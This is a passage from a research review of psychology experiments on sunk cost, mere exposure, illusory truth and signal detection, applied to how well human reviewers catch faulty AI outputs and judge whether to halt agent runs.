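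These averages probably overstate the effect of sunk cost alone. Most of the experiments used imaginary scenarios in which the experimenter pointed out the past spending, and many of the experiments on progress decisions did not separate sunk cost from other influences, such as how close the project was to completion.

### Weak, absent and reversed effects

Experiments with real consequences have often found a weaker sunk cost effect. Friedman and colleagues (2007) designed a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. When deciding whether to keep digging, most players ignored what the voyage had cost them. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, object that the players did not generate the sunk cost through their own actions, and that doing so may be important in producing the effect.

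Ashraf and colleagues (2010) sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices and found no consistent evidence that those who paid more used it more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite similar null results for mosquito nets and extra tutoring. They also cite an exception in Ecuador, where attendance was higher in schools whose pupils had to pay for uniforms. All these trials used discounts, which could hide a real sunk-cost effect if the mental-accounting model is right.

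Negrini and colleagues (2022) found that higher upfront costs made people less committed, the reverse of the sunk cost effect. One possible reason, from Heath (cited by Ronayne and colleagues), is that people set a mental budget for an activity and stop when they have used it up, even if going on would be worthwhile.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues designed an online experiment to avoid the theatre study's flaw. Participants first earned some money, then could buy a ticket to a game that paid them for counting zeros. They knew beforehand that the ticket price would be set at random to $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, so they could not infer anything about the game from it. Among 1,806 people, paying $2 more increased playing time by 1.1 minutes, compared with an average playing time of about 14 minutes. This effect was 0.09 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the pooled average for utilization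 decisions. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance on a one-sided test, but met it with controls for demographics.

By a standard calculation, a two-group experiment would need about 3,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, but a typical study in this field has between 100 and 500. Null results from small studies are therefore compatible with a weak effect, though not with one as strong as the aeroplane story suggests.

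The same researchers also ran an experiment on YouTube, in which the sunk cost was time. They used a browser extension to make viewers wait 0, 5 or 10 seconds before they could skip an advertisement. Across 11,328 videos, the length of the wait had no significant overall effect on how long people watched. Viewers with the 10-second wait spent 35% longer on advertisements than those with no wait, but they were also 5.2 percentage points more likely to leave before the video began. A longer wait can thus drive people away before they have spent enough time to feel committed.

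Ronayne and colleagues found a stronger effect when people had worked for what they might give up. Participants counted letters in blocks of Latin text, and those who did well enough earned a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of winning $10. They then received an unexpected offer to swap it for one with a 20% chance of the same prize. Of the 268 people who had earned the worse ticket, 23% kept it. Some of this might be the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. To measure that effect, the researchers gave another 197 people the worse ticket without any work, and 7% kept it. The 16-point difference is better evidence for sunk cost than the ski trips, because the second ticket was clearly better and the swap was free.

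Participants were less likely to keep the worse ticket if they did well on questions with tempting wrong answers or had stronger verbal reasoning, which Ronayne and colleagues treat as a measure of accumulated knowledge. They suggest that experience helps people recognise a sunk-cost situation, and that choosing well then takes little brainpower.

### Mental effort

Reviewers mostly put in mental effort rather than their own money, so experiments on mental effort are closer to their situation. In an early experiment by Cunha and Caldieraro (2009), people imagined choosing a product and then learned of a slightly better one. Those who had thought harder about the first choice were more likely to stick with it. Otto (2010) tried three times to replicate this and failed.

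Otto later joined a team that looked at progress decisions instead. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, tested 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online. Each trial was a made-up project that went as follows:

1. The participant saw how hard an arithmetic problem would be and the project's chance of success, which was 40%, 50% or 60%. She had five seconds to accept or refuse the project.
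2. If she accepted, she had to solve the problem, such as 5 + 7 − 4 + 3, in a few seconds.
3. A third of the projects ended there. In the rest, she learned that the project needed one more problem, and saw a new difficulty level and new odds.
4. She then chose whether to solve that problem or abandon the project and any reward from it.

Participants expected $1 for each success among five projects drawn at random. They knew that success depended only on the stated odds, not on whether their answers were right. Bogdanov and colleagues compared choices at step 4 with first choices in projects that needed only one problem. The table shows the chance, calculated from their regression results, that a typical participant would take on the next problem at 50% odds of success.

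| Next problem | No earlier problem | After an easier one | After a harder one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, laboratory | 84% | 96% | 94% |
| Harder, laboratory | 63% | 89% | 93% |
| Easier, online | 75% | 96% | 93% |
| Harder, online | 48% | 86% | 93% |

Having already solved a problem multiplied the odds of continuing by about 4.5 in the laboratory and 8 online. A ten-point improvement in the project's chance of success had about the same effect. In the laboratory, 84% of participants showed the sunk-cost effect, as did 92% online.

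However, the prospects in these comparisons weren't equal. At the first choice, a participant didn't know whether one problem would be enough to finish the project, and for two thirds of projects it wasn't. At the second choice, one more problem would finish the project. Less work remained on average, so even an unbiased person should have been more willing to go on.

Selection could also account for part of the rise, because people reached the second choice only if they had accepted the project at first. Suppose someone is alert half the time and tired the other half, and accepts every project when alert but only a quarter when tired. She accepts 62.5% of first offers. But she is alert for four fifths of the projects that reach a second choice, so if her state lasts through the trial, she will accept 85% of second offers without any sunk-cost effect. Real moods are probably less extreme,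 but the raw comparison could still overstate the sunk-cost effect.

The comparison between an easier and a harder first problem is more informative, since the remaining work is the same. Overall, the effort spent on the first problem made no difference to people's willingness to continue. When the next problem was hard, people were more willing to continue if the first had also been hard, by four points in the laboratory and seven online. When the next problem was easy, the regression results suggest a slight difference in the opposite direction, which would not be expected from a sunk-cost effect. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that solving a hard problem may have made people more confident about another, and that they cannot fully separate effort from time because harder problems took slightly longer.

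They suggest that earlier experiments failed because a person choosing between two products gets something either way, whereas someone who abandons a project loses everything she put in. This is plausible but untested. But Ronayne and colleagues found an effect of earlier work when people chose between two tickets.

### Time spent or nearness to the end

In five studies with seven samples, Thorsteinson and Billings (2024) examined decisions about whether to continue something already started, varying time spent and nearness to completion separately. In the first two samples, nearness to completion strongly affected people's willingness to continue, and time already spent had a weaker effect. The effect of time spent was larger when the aim was to accomplish something, such as writing a class paper, than when it was enjoyment, such as watching a television programme. This effect persisted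 even when people knew they had enough time to complete an alternative project.

The effect of time disappeared when the researchers tested actual behaviour instead of using stories. It was also absent when they presented the same behavioural task as a story, so the difference may come from the task rather than from whether people did it or only imagined it. They conclude that time already spent has at most a small effect, some of which may be the completion effect.

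Sunk time may have a weaker effect than sunk money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023) reports that Soman found this difference in 2001, and that the effect of sunk time grew when people were led to account for time as they would for money.

### Other people's investments

People may also persist because of what someone else has spent. In *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 people and found that other people's past costs affected participants' choices. The effect did not depend on how close participants felt to the other person, or on whether that person would see them honour the investment. Self-justification cannot easily explain this, since people don't need to defend a decision that someone else made.

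Avoiding waste is a more natural explanation for the sunk cost effect. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* replicated two of three older studies and found that people in one scenario rated minimising waste as their most important reason. But the effect may not require waste. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* reports four experiments with 1,481 people, including scenarios where the invested resource could be put to another use.

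Those choices were mostly imagined. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants did an actual task, and persisted more when they or a partner had already put effort into it. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision. This fits Olivola's results, because being watched could make people more persistent in general without making them more sensitive to someone else's costs.

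### Applying the results to reviewers

None of these experiments involved a person supervising an AI system, so we can only infer how their results apply to reviewers. The inference is most direct for decisions to continue or halt a run, because these are progress decisions like those in the aeroplane story and the arithmetic task. Suppose half of reviewers would continue a certain run if little had been spent on it so far. If heavy spending shifts their inclinations by the pooled average for progress decisions, about 67% would continue. If it shifts them by only 0.09 standard deviations, 54% would. The smaller shift comes from a counting game, but that experiment was larger and better controlled than most, so it would be unwise to assume the larger shift.

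Either way, the effect should matter most when the decision is close. The engineer with the failing database migration estimated a one-in-five chance of success, which made the next $1,000 a poor bet. If past spending raised her estimate by seven points, as it did for the students judging the plane, she would put the chance at 27%, value continuing at $1,080, and go ahead. The arithmetic task rules out this error by displaying the odds, but a reviewer usually has to estimate them. This reasoning assumes that an engineer reading a log misjudges chances in the same way as a student reading a short story.

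The results on mental effort suggest that the first hour of checking an agent's work could increase a reviewer's commitment to continuing more than the fifth hour does. In the arithmetic task, participants were much more willing to continue once they had started, but extra effort added little. However, much of the increase after starting may reflect how much work remained and selection effects, and a few seconds of arithmetic is a poor model of an afternoon spent reading code. The studies of time suggest that a reviewer who keeps a run going after six hours may be doing so more because the progress bar is at 90% than because of the hours already spent.

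The experiment in which people kept a lottery ticket because they had worked for it is the closest parallel to accepting a single AI output. A reviewer who has spent an hour getting a model to produce a report might likewise keep it when a better one is available. Reports are harder to compare than a 10% and a 20% chance of $10, which could make the bias easier to give in to, though no experiment described here tested this.

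Handing the decision to a colleague may not remove the influence of past spending, since people are also influenced by sunk costs that others have borne. An engineer who takes over a run could feel bound by her predecessor's hours of work. It is less clear whether reviewers would also feel that the agent's own work should not go to waste. The participants in these experiments were responding to what other people had given up, whereas an agent that has run all night has given up nothing, although the company has paid for the run.

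## Experiments on familiarity

In experiments on familiarity, people see some items more often than others and then judge all the items. In some experiments they rate how much they like each item, and in others they rate how true it seems. Few experiments have people approve anything, so applying the results to reviewers means inferring approval from liking or belief. Most also repeat the item itself, such as a word, a face or a sentence, whereas someone who reviews hundreds of outputs from one model mostly sees new content in a familiar style.

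### Mere exposure

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even if nothing good came of those encounters. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named it in 1968. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he showed English speakers nonsense words, ideographs and photographs of men's faces between 0 and 25 times each. They liked all three more the more often they saw them, with the steepest increase over the first few showings.

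Bornstein (1989) pooled roughly 200 experiments and found a correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, close to the pooled average for sunk cost. Publication bias may have inflated this correlation, and some later attempts to find the effect have failed. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which younger and older adults saw 24 faces a varying number of times and then rated how much they would like each of 48 people. The researchers followed the methods of successful experiments but reported "substantial evidence against" an effect of repetition.

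Too much repetition can make people like something less. Montoya and colleagues (2017) fitted 268 curves to data from 81 articles and found that liking typically rises, peaks and then falls. The turning point depends on the material. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment on exposure to fictitious news media, states that about 10 showings reliably raise liking, but that the effect can reverse for some stimuli, especially at 30 or more showings.

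The effect of familiarity may also depend on attention. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner played people some pieces of music more often than others. Those who heard the music incidentally most liked the pieces they had heard most often. Among those who listened closely, liking for the most realistic music rose with repetition and then fell. A reviewer who reads every output carefully might therefore tire of a model's style sooner than someone who skims.

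### Whether a style can become more likeable

If these results apply directly to model outputs, a reviewer will like a model's style more over the first ten or so outputs and may begin to tire of it after thirty. But those numbers come from repeating identical items. Reading hundreds of different reports in one style might be less boring than reading one report hundreds of times, or might not feel like repetition at all.

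What else the reviewer reads may also matter. *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* (Mrkva and Van Boven, 2020) argues that repetition increases liking largely by making an item stand out from others around it. Mrkva and Van Boven compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times and rated them from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.77 when the other characters appeared three times, 0.20 when they appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when they appeared 243 times. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so Mrkva and Van Boven ran their own experiments that varied relative and absolute frequency separately. Only relative frequency had a significant effect on liking.

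If they are right, a reviewer who reads only one model's work may not come to like it much more, because the reviewer has nothing to compare it with. The effect should be stronger for someone who reads nine reports from a familiar model for every one from a new model, which could matter when a hospital tries out a replacement for its current system. But the evidence on contrast is mixed. Bornstein found no significant effect when people saw only one item per presentation, while Montoya and colleagues found that liking rose and then fell whether or not other items were mixed in.

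Few experiments have tested whether liking spreads from the items people have seen to new ones of the same kind. In a 2022 dissertation, *The cognitive-affective mechanisms of the mere exposure effect*, Pestonji showed people members of a category before asking them to rate a new one, and found no effect. But repeating the identical item had no effect in these experiments either, so the method may have been at fault.

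*Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* comes closer to testing a style. People rated how acceptable sentences were while certain grammatical constructions kept recurring. Ratings rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale early on, then levelled off. This suggests a small benefit from familiar phrasing, although participants may have settled on a fixed rating for each type of sentence. People may also find a sentence acceptable without liking it.

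A reviewer may also have bad experiences with a style. Simply Psychology describes a 1974 experiment in which Zajonc and colleagues repeatedly showed participants photographs of people labelled as criminals or as scholarly contributors. When the researchers reinforced the label, for example by adding a photograph of the crime, participants liked the supposed criminals less with each exposure. Without reinforcement, participants came to like both groups more. By analogy, a reviewer who keeps finding errors in a model's confident prose could grow to dislike that style.

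### Repeated statements seem truer

Repetition also makes people more likely to believe a statement, which is called the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977). College students rated the truth of 60 statements across three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated and others appeared only once. *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives one of the false statements, that only technically advanced societies have divorce. Students rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

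Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies of the illusory truth effect. The effect was 0.53 standard deviations when they compared repeated statements with new ones, and 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies and 31,184 people. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that null results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.37.

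The effect is also long-lasting. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021), a study whose plan a journal had reviewed beforehand, analysed data from 567 people and found the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Repeated statements had an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones. Unlike liking, belief shows no sign of falling after many repetitions. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) repeated trivia up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept increasing.

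For reviewers, the most relevant result in Ye and colleagues' analysis concerns what people were doing when they first saw a statement:

| Task at first reading | Size of the later effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Reading or listening passively | 0.47 |
| An unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| Judging whether the statement was true | 0.10 |

People who judged whether a statement was true when they first saw it were much less affected by seeing it again, and the estimate of 0.10 is compatible with no effect. Reviewers are supposed to make this judgment. An engineer who asks whether a backup is complete when an agent first reports it should be less swayed by the next three reports than one who skims the first report. But Ye and colleagues add that the protection seems to disappear after about two days, so it may not help much with a claim that recurs in weekly reports.

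Rewording doesn't seem to weaken the effect. In the pooled data, reworded statements with the same meaning gained at least as much credibility as verbatim repeats, though only 16 of the 366 estimates came from such statements. This matters for AI because a language model can state the same claim in many ways. *AI-Paraphrasing Increases Perceptions of Social Consensus & Belief in False Information* reports a preregistered experiment that used a language model to reword messages that real disinformation campaigns had copied and pasted. The rewording made people more likely to believe false claims and to think that others agreed with those claims. However, the messages were meant to look like they came from many people, whereas a reviewer usually knows that all the versions come from one system.

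Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, found that people judged images they had seen before as more credible than new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated. Repeating a claim may also make its source seem more credible, an effect that *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) examines in four preregistered experiments. If the same is true of AI systems, an agent that keeps repeating one claim could seem more trustworthy in its other claims.

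None of these studies involved professional reviewers, and most research on illusory truth uses trivia. The effect also varies with the material, and was only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people read social media posts more warily. A reviewer checking an AI's work might be similarly wary.

The illusory truth effect concerns repeated claims, so it predicts that a reviewer will be more likely to believe a drug dose that a model has stated in ten earlier reports. It doesn't predict that she will believe a new dose because the report is written in the same style as the last ten.

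### When people know the answer

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), by the psychologist Lisa Fazio and colleagues, showed that repetition made statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" seem truer even when they contradicted what participants knew. Such studies tested participants' knowledge after the repetition, which could have affected their answers. In *Repetition increases Perceived Truth even for Known Falsehoods*, Fazio (2020) tested knowledge first and still found the illusory truth effect.

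In *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) found that repetition increased belief in statements at every level of plausibility, but belief in some obvious falsehoods started so low that people still rated them as false.

Researchers disagree about what happens in a person's mind when knowledge and ease conflict. On a fluency-first account, someone who finds a statement easy to process calls it true, and searches her memory only if it doesn't feel easy. On a knowledge-first account, she searches her memory first and relies on ease only if that fails. Let F be the chance that ease settles the matter, K the chance that she recalls the right answer when she searches, and G the chance that she guesses "true" if she has nothing else to go on. Her chance of accepting a false statement is then:

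- F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G if fluency comes first
- (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G] if knowledge comes first

Suppose repetition raises F from 20% to 40%, and G is 50%. The accounts then make similar predictions for a novice but very different ones for an expert:

| Reviewer | Account | Accepts a new falsehood | Accepts a repeated falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (K = 10%) | Fluency first | 56% | 67% |
| Novice (K = 10%) | Knowledge first | 54% | 63% |
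| Expert (K = 90%) | Fluency first | 24% | 43% |
| Expert (K = 90%) | Knowledge first | 6% | 7% |

The 2015 paper favoured the fluency-first account. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) re-examined seven datasets with revised models and found that both accounts fitted them about equally well. The researchers then ran two new experiments with 324 people in total. In the first, repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results much better. It also fitted better in the second experiment, in which a hint before each statement made people far more accurate. But the hint did not significantly reduce the effect of repetition, which fits poorly with the idea that knowledge protects people.

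An expert reviewer therefore probably won't accept a blatant error just because she has seen it before. The risk may be greater with claims that she could check but doesn't know offhand, such as the default setting of an unfamiliar software library.

### Ease of reading

The usual explanation for illusory truth is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake this ease, called processing fluency, for truth. To test this, researchers can make a statement easier or harder to read without repeating it or changing its content. In an experiment described in *Processing of veracity cues*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) printed true and false statements in black or yellow on a white background. Participants judged the black statements true more often than chance and the yellow ones, which were harder to read, about as often as chance, regardless of whether the statements were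 actually true.

*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* reviews 30 similar experiments. In one, people rated aphorisms as more accurate when they rhymed. In another, people who read exercise instructions in a hard-to-read font thought the exercise would take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it.

Alter and colleagues reported that people solved reasoning problems more accurately when the text was in a hard-to-read font, as if the difficulty made them think harder. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* notes that others have had trouble replicating this. It adds that both the original study and a failed replication measured only the proportion of correct answers. With that measure alone, researchers can't tell whether the font changed how well people distinguish good arguments from bad ones or how willing they are to accept arguments in general.

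Fluency is the best reason to think a familiar style could affect belief. Someone who has read hundreds of a model's reports knows where to find the conclusion and what the stock phrases mean, so the next report takes less effort to read even if all its claims are new. If she mistakes that ease for accuracy, she will be too ready to believe the report. This is plausible, but the experiments with fonts and colours changed how text looked for a few minutes and did not test the effect of months spent reading one style.

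### Noticing why something feels easy

People who know why something feels easy can disregard that ease when judging quality, which psychologists call discounting. For example, a reader may realise that a page is easy to read because of its large print. Mrkva and Van Boven describe Bornstein and D'Agostino's theory of how this works for liking. Repetition makes an item easier to process, and the person looks for an explanation of the ease. She concludes that she likes the item unless she realises she has seen it before, in which case she can attribute the ease to repetition and discount it.

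*When twice is better than once* offers some support. Participants liked repeated items more if other items came in between, but not if the repeats were consecutive. One explanation is that people expect an item to be easy to process right after seeing it, so they don't mistake the ease for liking.

If the theory is right, repetition should increase liking most when people don't notice it. In an experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), participants saw shapes for about a thousandth of a second. They couldn't later tell which shapes they had seen, but they preferred those shapes to new ones about 60% of the time. *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect* (Bornstein and D'Agostino, 1992) points out that Bornstein's pooled data also showed larger effects when people weren't aware of having seen the items. But *Exposure Is Not Enough* (de Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) checked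 awareness on every trial and found that repetition increased liking only when people had consciously seen the items.

Discounting is harder to show for belief. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, warning people that some statements might be false made no significant difference, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the final judgment. But explicit signs that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, so that repeated falsehoods seemed less true than new statements. People can also learn to distrust ease in general if they find during an experiment that easy statements tend to be false.

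A reviewer who knows that a model writes smoothly whether or not it is right can explain why its work feels easy to read, so in principle she could discount that feeling. But this general knowledge may have little effect, as seems to be the case with general warnings. Finding specific errors in the model's smoothest reports is more likely to help.

### From belief to approval

Liking a model's output is different from believing it. A reviewer may enjoy its style while doubting its figures, or trust a report that bores her. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* points out that most studies of illusory truth ask only about truth, so they can't show whether repetition affects belief specifically or would raise any rating. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), participants rate statements on one attribute first and on the same or another attribute later, which shows whether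 truth ratings rise more than the others.

Approval is also different because it is an action with consequences. A few experiments measure something close to it. Simply Psychology describes a study in which a researcher put up 0, 20 or 200 posters for a fictitious candidate for editor of a student publication, and students who had seen the posters were more likely to vote for the candidate. *Headlines win elections* also found that exposure changed votes, even with 40 showings, a number chosen to make the effect hard to find. But a reviewer can usually open the file, while voters choosing between strangers have little information besides familiarity.

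If a reviewer does approve whatever seems true enough, the pooled estimates can be used to roughly calculate the effect of repetition. Suppose she catches 90% of false claims when they are new and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If repetition makes every claim seem truer by 0.37 standard deviations, and she doesn't raise her standard, she will catch only 82% of false claims and wrongly reject about 2% of true ones. Among 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false, she makes fewer mistakes overall because she wrongly rejects about 22 true claims instead of 49, but she misses about four false claims instead of two, and those are the dangerous mistakes. If she judged each claim carefully the first time, the smaller estimate of 0.10 may apply, and she would still catch 88% of false claims.

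## How reviewer error is measured

That estimate was based on the assumption that repetition makes a reviewer more willing to believe every claim but doesn't change her ability to tell true claims from false ones. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure that willingness and ability separately. Psychologists have long used it to study how people detect faint signals. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

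### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects it if it looks suspicious enough. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some faulty ones. If the levels of suspicion follow a bell curve for each kind of output, and both curves have the same spread, two numbers describe the reviewer. Sensitivity (d′, or "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to reject outputs, measured from the midpoint between the centres.

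*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the formulas for both. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, they are:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, the centre, and z(5%) is −1.64, because 5% of the curve lies more than 1.64 standard deviations below the centre. A reviewer with a d′ of zero is guessing. A reviewer with a positive c wants more evidence than a neutral reviewer would before rejecting anything. Researchers call this "conservative", though it makes the reviewer lenient towards the AI.

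Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a reviewer catches 10 of them but wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 sound ones. Her hit rate is 50% and her false-alarm rate is 5%, so her d′ is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64 and her criterion is half of that, 0.82. She approves 94.1% of the outputs. Someone who rejected 59 outputs at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about one faulty output.

The table compares her with that person and with two others who miss more faults than she does.

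| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 | 94.1% |
| Equally able but more lenient | 31% | 1.6% | 1.64 | 1.32 | 97.8% |
| Equally lenient but less able | 31% | 12.6% | 0.64 | 0.82 | 87.0% |
| Rejects 59 at random | 6% | 6% | 0 | 1.56 | 94.1% |

The more lenient reviewer could catch more faults by being stricter and would still reject few sound outputs. The less able reviewer already rejects an eighth of the sound outputs, so she needs better evidence or more time.

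A criterion of 0.82 is too lenient if it is higher than the criterion that minimises harm. That criterion is ln[(1 − p)/(pk)]/d′, where p is the share of outputs that are faulty and k is the harm of missing a fault divided by the harm of rejecting a sound output. For the reviewer in the example, 0.82 is about right if missing a fault is 13 times as harmful as rejecting a sound output. If both mistakes were equally harmful, her best criterion would be 2.37, and she would catch only about one fault in 20.

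### Which of the two a bias moves

A bias that makes both sound and unsound outputs look better shifts the criterion. A familiar claim or an easy-to-read style would have this effect if it reassured the reviewer equally about good and bad work. In the example of repeated claims, the reviewer's hit rate fell from 90% to 82% and her false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 2%, so c rose from 0.18 to 0.55 while d′ stayed at 2.93.

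Past spending should also mainly affect the criterion. When the decision is whether to halt a run, a hit means halting one that should be stopped, and a reviewer influenced by sunk cost wants stronger evidence before halting it. But the completion effect would also raise the criterion, so a change in c cannot show which effect is responsible.

Automation bias could affect these measures in two ways. A reviewer who examines the evidence but then leans toward approving the output has mainly changed her criterion. One who skips the check changes both her criterion and her sensitivity (d′). If she reviews half of the outputs as carefully as before and approves the rest unread, a hit rate of 90% becomes 45% and a false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 2.5%. Her d′ falls from 2.93 to 1.83, and her criterion rises from 0.18 to 1.04. The two measures could therefore help to distinguish reviewers who check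 the evidence but still defer to the AI from those who don't check.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a change in criterion that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered people's criterion for saying the theme was present by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what accompanied them, while sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People who could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those who worked alone.

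The baseline criterion was about 1.16, which means people were reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it is evidence only that people's standard changed, not that it got worse. The results also don't establish Benk and Miller's conclusion that experts are as susceptible as novices. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity and a similar criterion, but all the participants came from the general public, and a similar criterion overall doesn't mean that recommendations moved both groups equally.

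A bias in the criterion can also look like a loss of ability if researchers pool different kinds of output. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 for every kind of text but is lenient with conventional text (c = 1) and strict with unusual text (c = −1). She catches 50% of the faulty conventional outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of the sound ones. For unusual outputs, the rates are 98% and 50%. If half of the faulty outputs and half of the sound outputs are conventional, her pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. A researcher looking for typicality bias therefore has to calculate d′ and c separately for each style.

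### Planted errors

Calculating a hit rate requires knowing which outputs are faulty. In ordinary work, an employer can recheck the 59 outputs a reviewer rejected, but the faults she missed are among the 941 she approved. One solution is to plant known faults among the items under review and count how many she catches. The tester then has to withdraw any she missed before someone acts on them.

A reviewer's measured hit rate depends on which errors the tester plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems reviewed astrophysics and machine learning papers containing 357 inserted errors. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. Three of the better systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest caught fewer than 5% of the blatant ones. Suppose a human reviewer catches 80% of blatant errors and 40% of subtle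 ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give her a hit rate of 60%, but if nine in ten real errors are subtle, her true rate is 44%.

Invented errors may also be unlike a model's own. A tester might change a dose from 5 mg to 500 mg, whereas the model might give a plausible dose for the wrong patient. Testers could instead plant mistakes that the model made earlier, but somebody has already noticed those, so they may be easier to catch than average.

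A test of reviewers needs correct outputs as well as planted errors, because a reviewer that rejects most correct work can still score almost perfectly on planted errors alone. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models always had access to a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied how much detail the models were given about how the recommending AI had checked its work. The models caught over 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the detail increased, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

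Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each rejection named the requirement that the recommendation broke, and 98% of the correct rejections did. This matters because a reviewer who rejects outputs for irrelevant reasons will catch some faults by accident.

The same problem can arise in studies of people. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) re-examines an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which medical students practised diagnosis with AI support and then worked alone. Students who had received feedback on every practice case were right on 56% of 30 later cases that depended on a hidden rule, compared with 48% and 46% in two groups without feedback. The right answer to all 30 cases was "positive". On 40 other cases the feedback group did slightly worse, and overall accuracy was about the same in each group. Herrera-Poyatos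 and colleagues point out that feedback may only have made students more likely to answer "positive", rather than helping them learn.

Reviewers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. Keeping the timing secret helps, but they may still learn to recognise planted errors by oddities such as a number in a different format.

Small samples also make these measurements imprecise. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her hit rate runs from about 30% to 70%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, that range corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 to 2.2. A tester would need about 96 planted errors to narrow the interval to ten percentage points either side. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in hit rate from 50% to 60%, the tester would need almost 400 planted errors before the improvement and as many after it.

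A perfect score is also a problem, because z(100%) is infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a common correction that replaces a score of N out of N with 1 − 1/(2N). A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 is then scored at 97.5%, and one who catches five out of five is scored at 90%. If both have a false-alarm rate of 5%, their d′ values are 3.60 and 2.93, although neither missed anything.

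### Rare faults are easier to miss

Planting more errors provides more data, but people behave differently when errors are common. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a target in cluttered images. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Missing targets more often when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

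Fleck and Mitroff replicated it with 20 young adults who searched for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and food. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, the rarity of the tool no longer had a significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people often saw the tool but had already answered out of habit. However, later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage found that allowing corrections did not remove the effect. Habitual answers seem more likely from a programmer who approves hundreds of commands a day than from a radiologist, who typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

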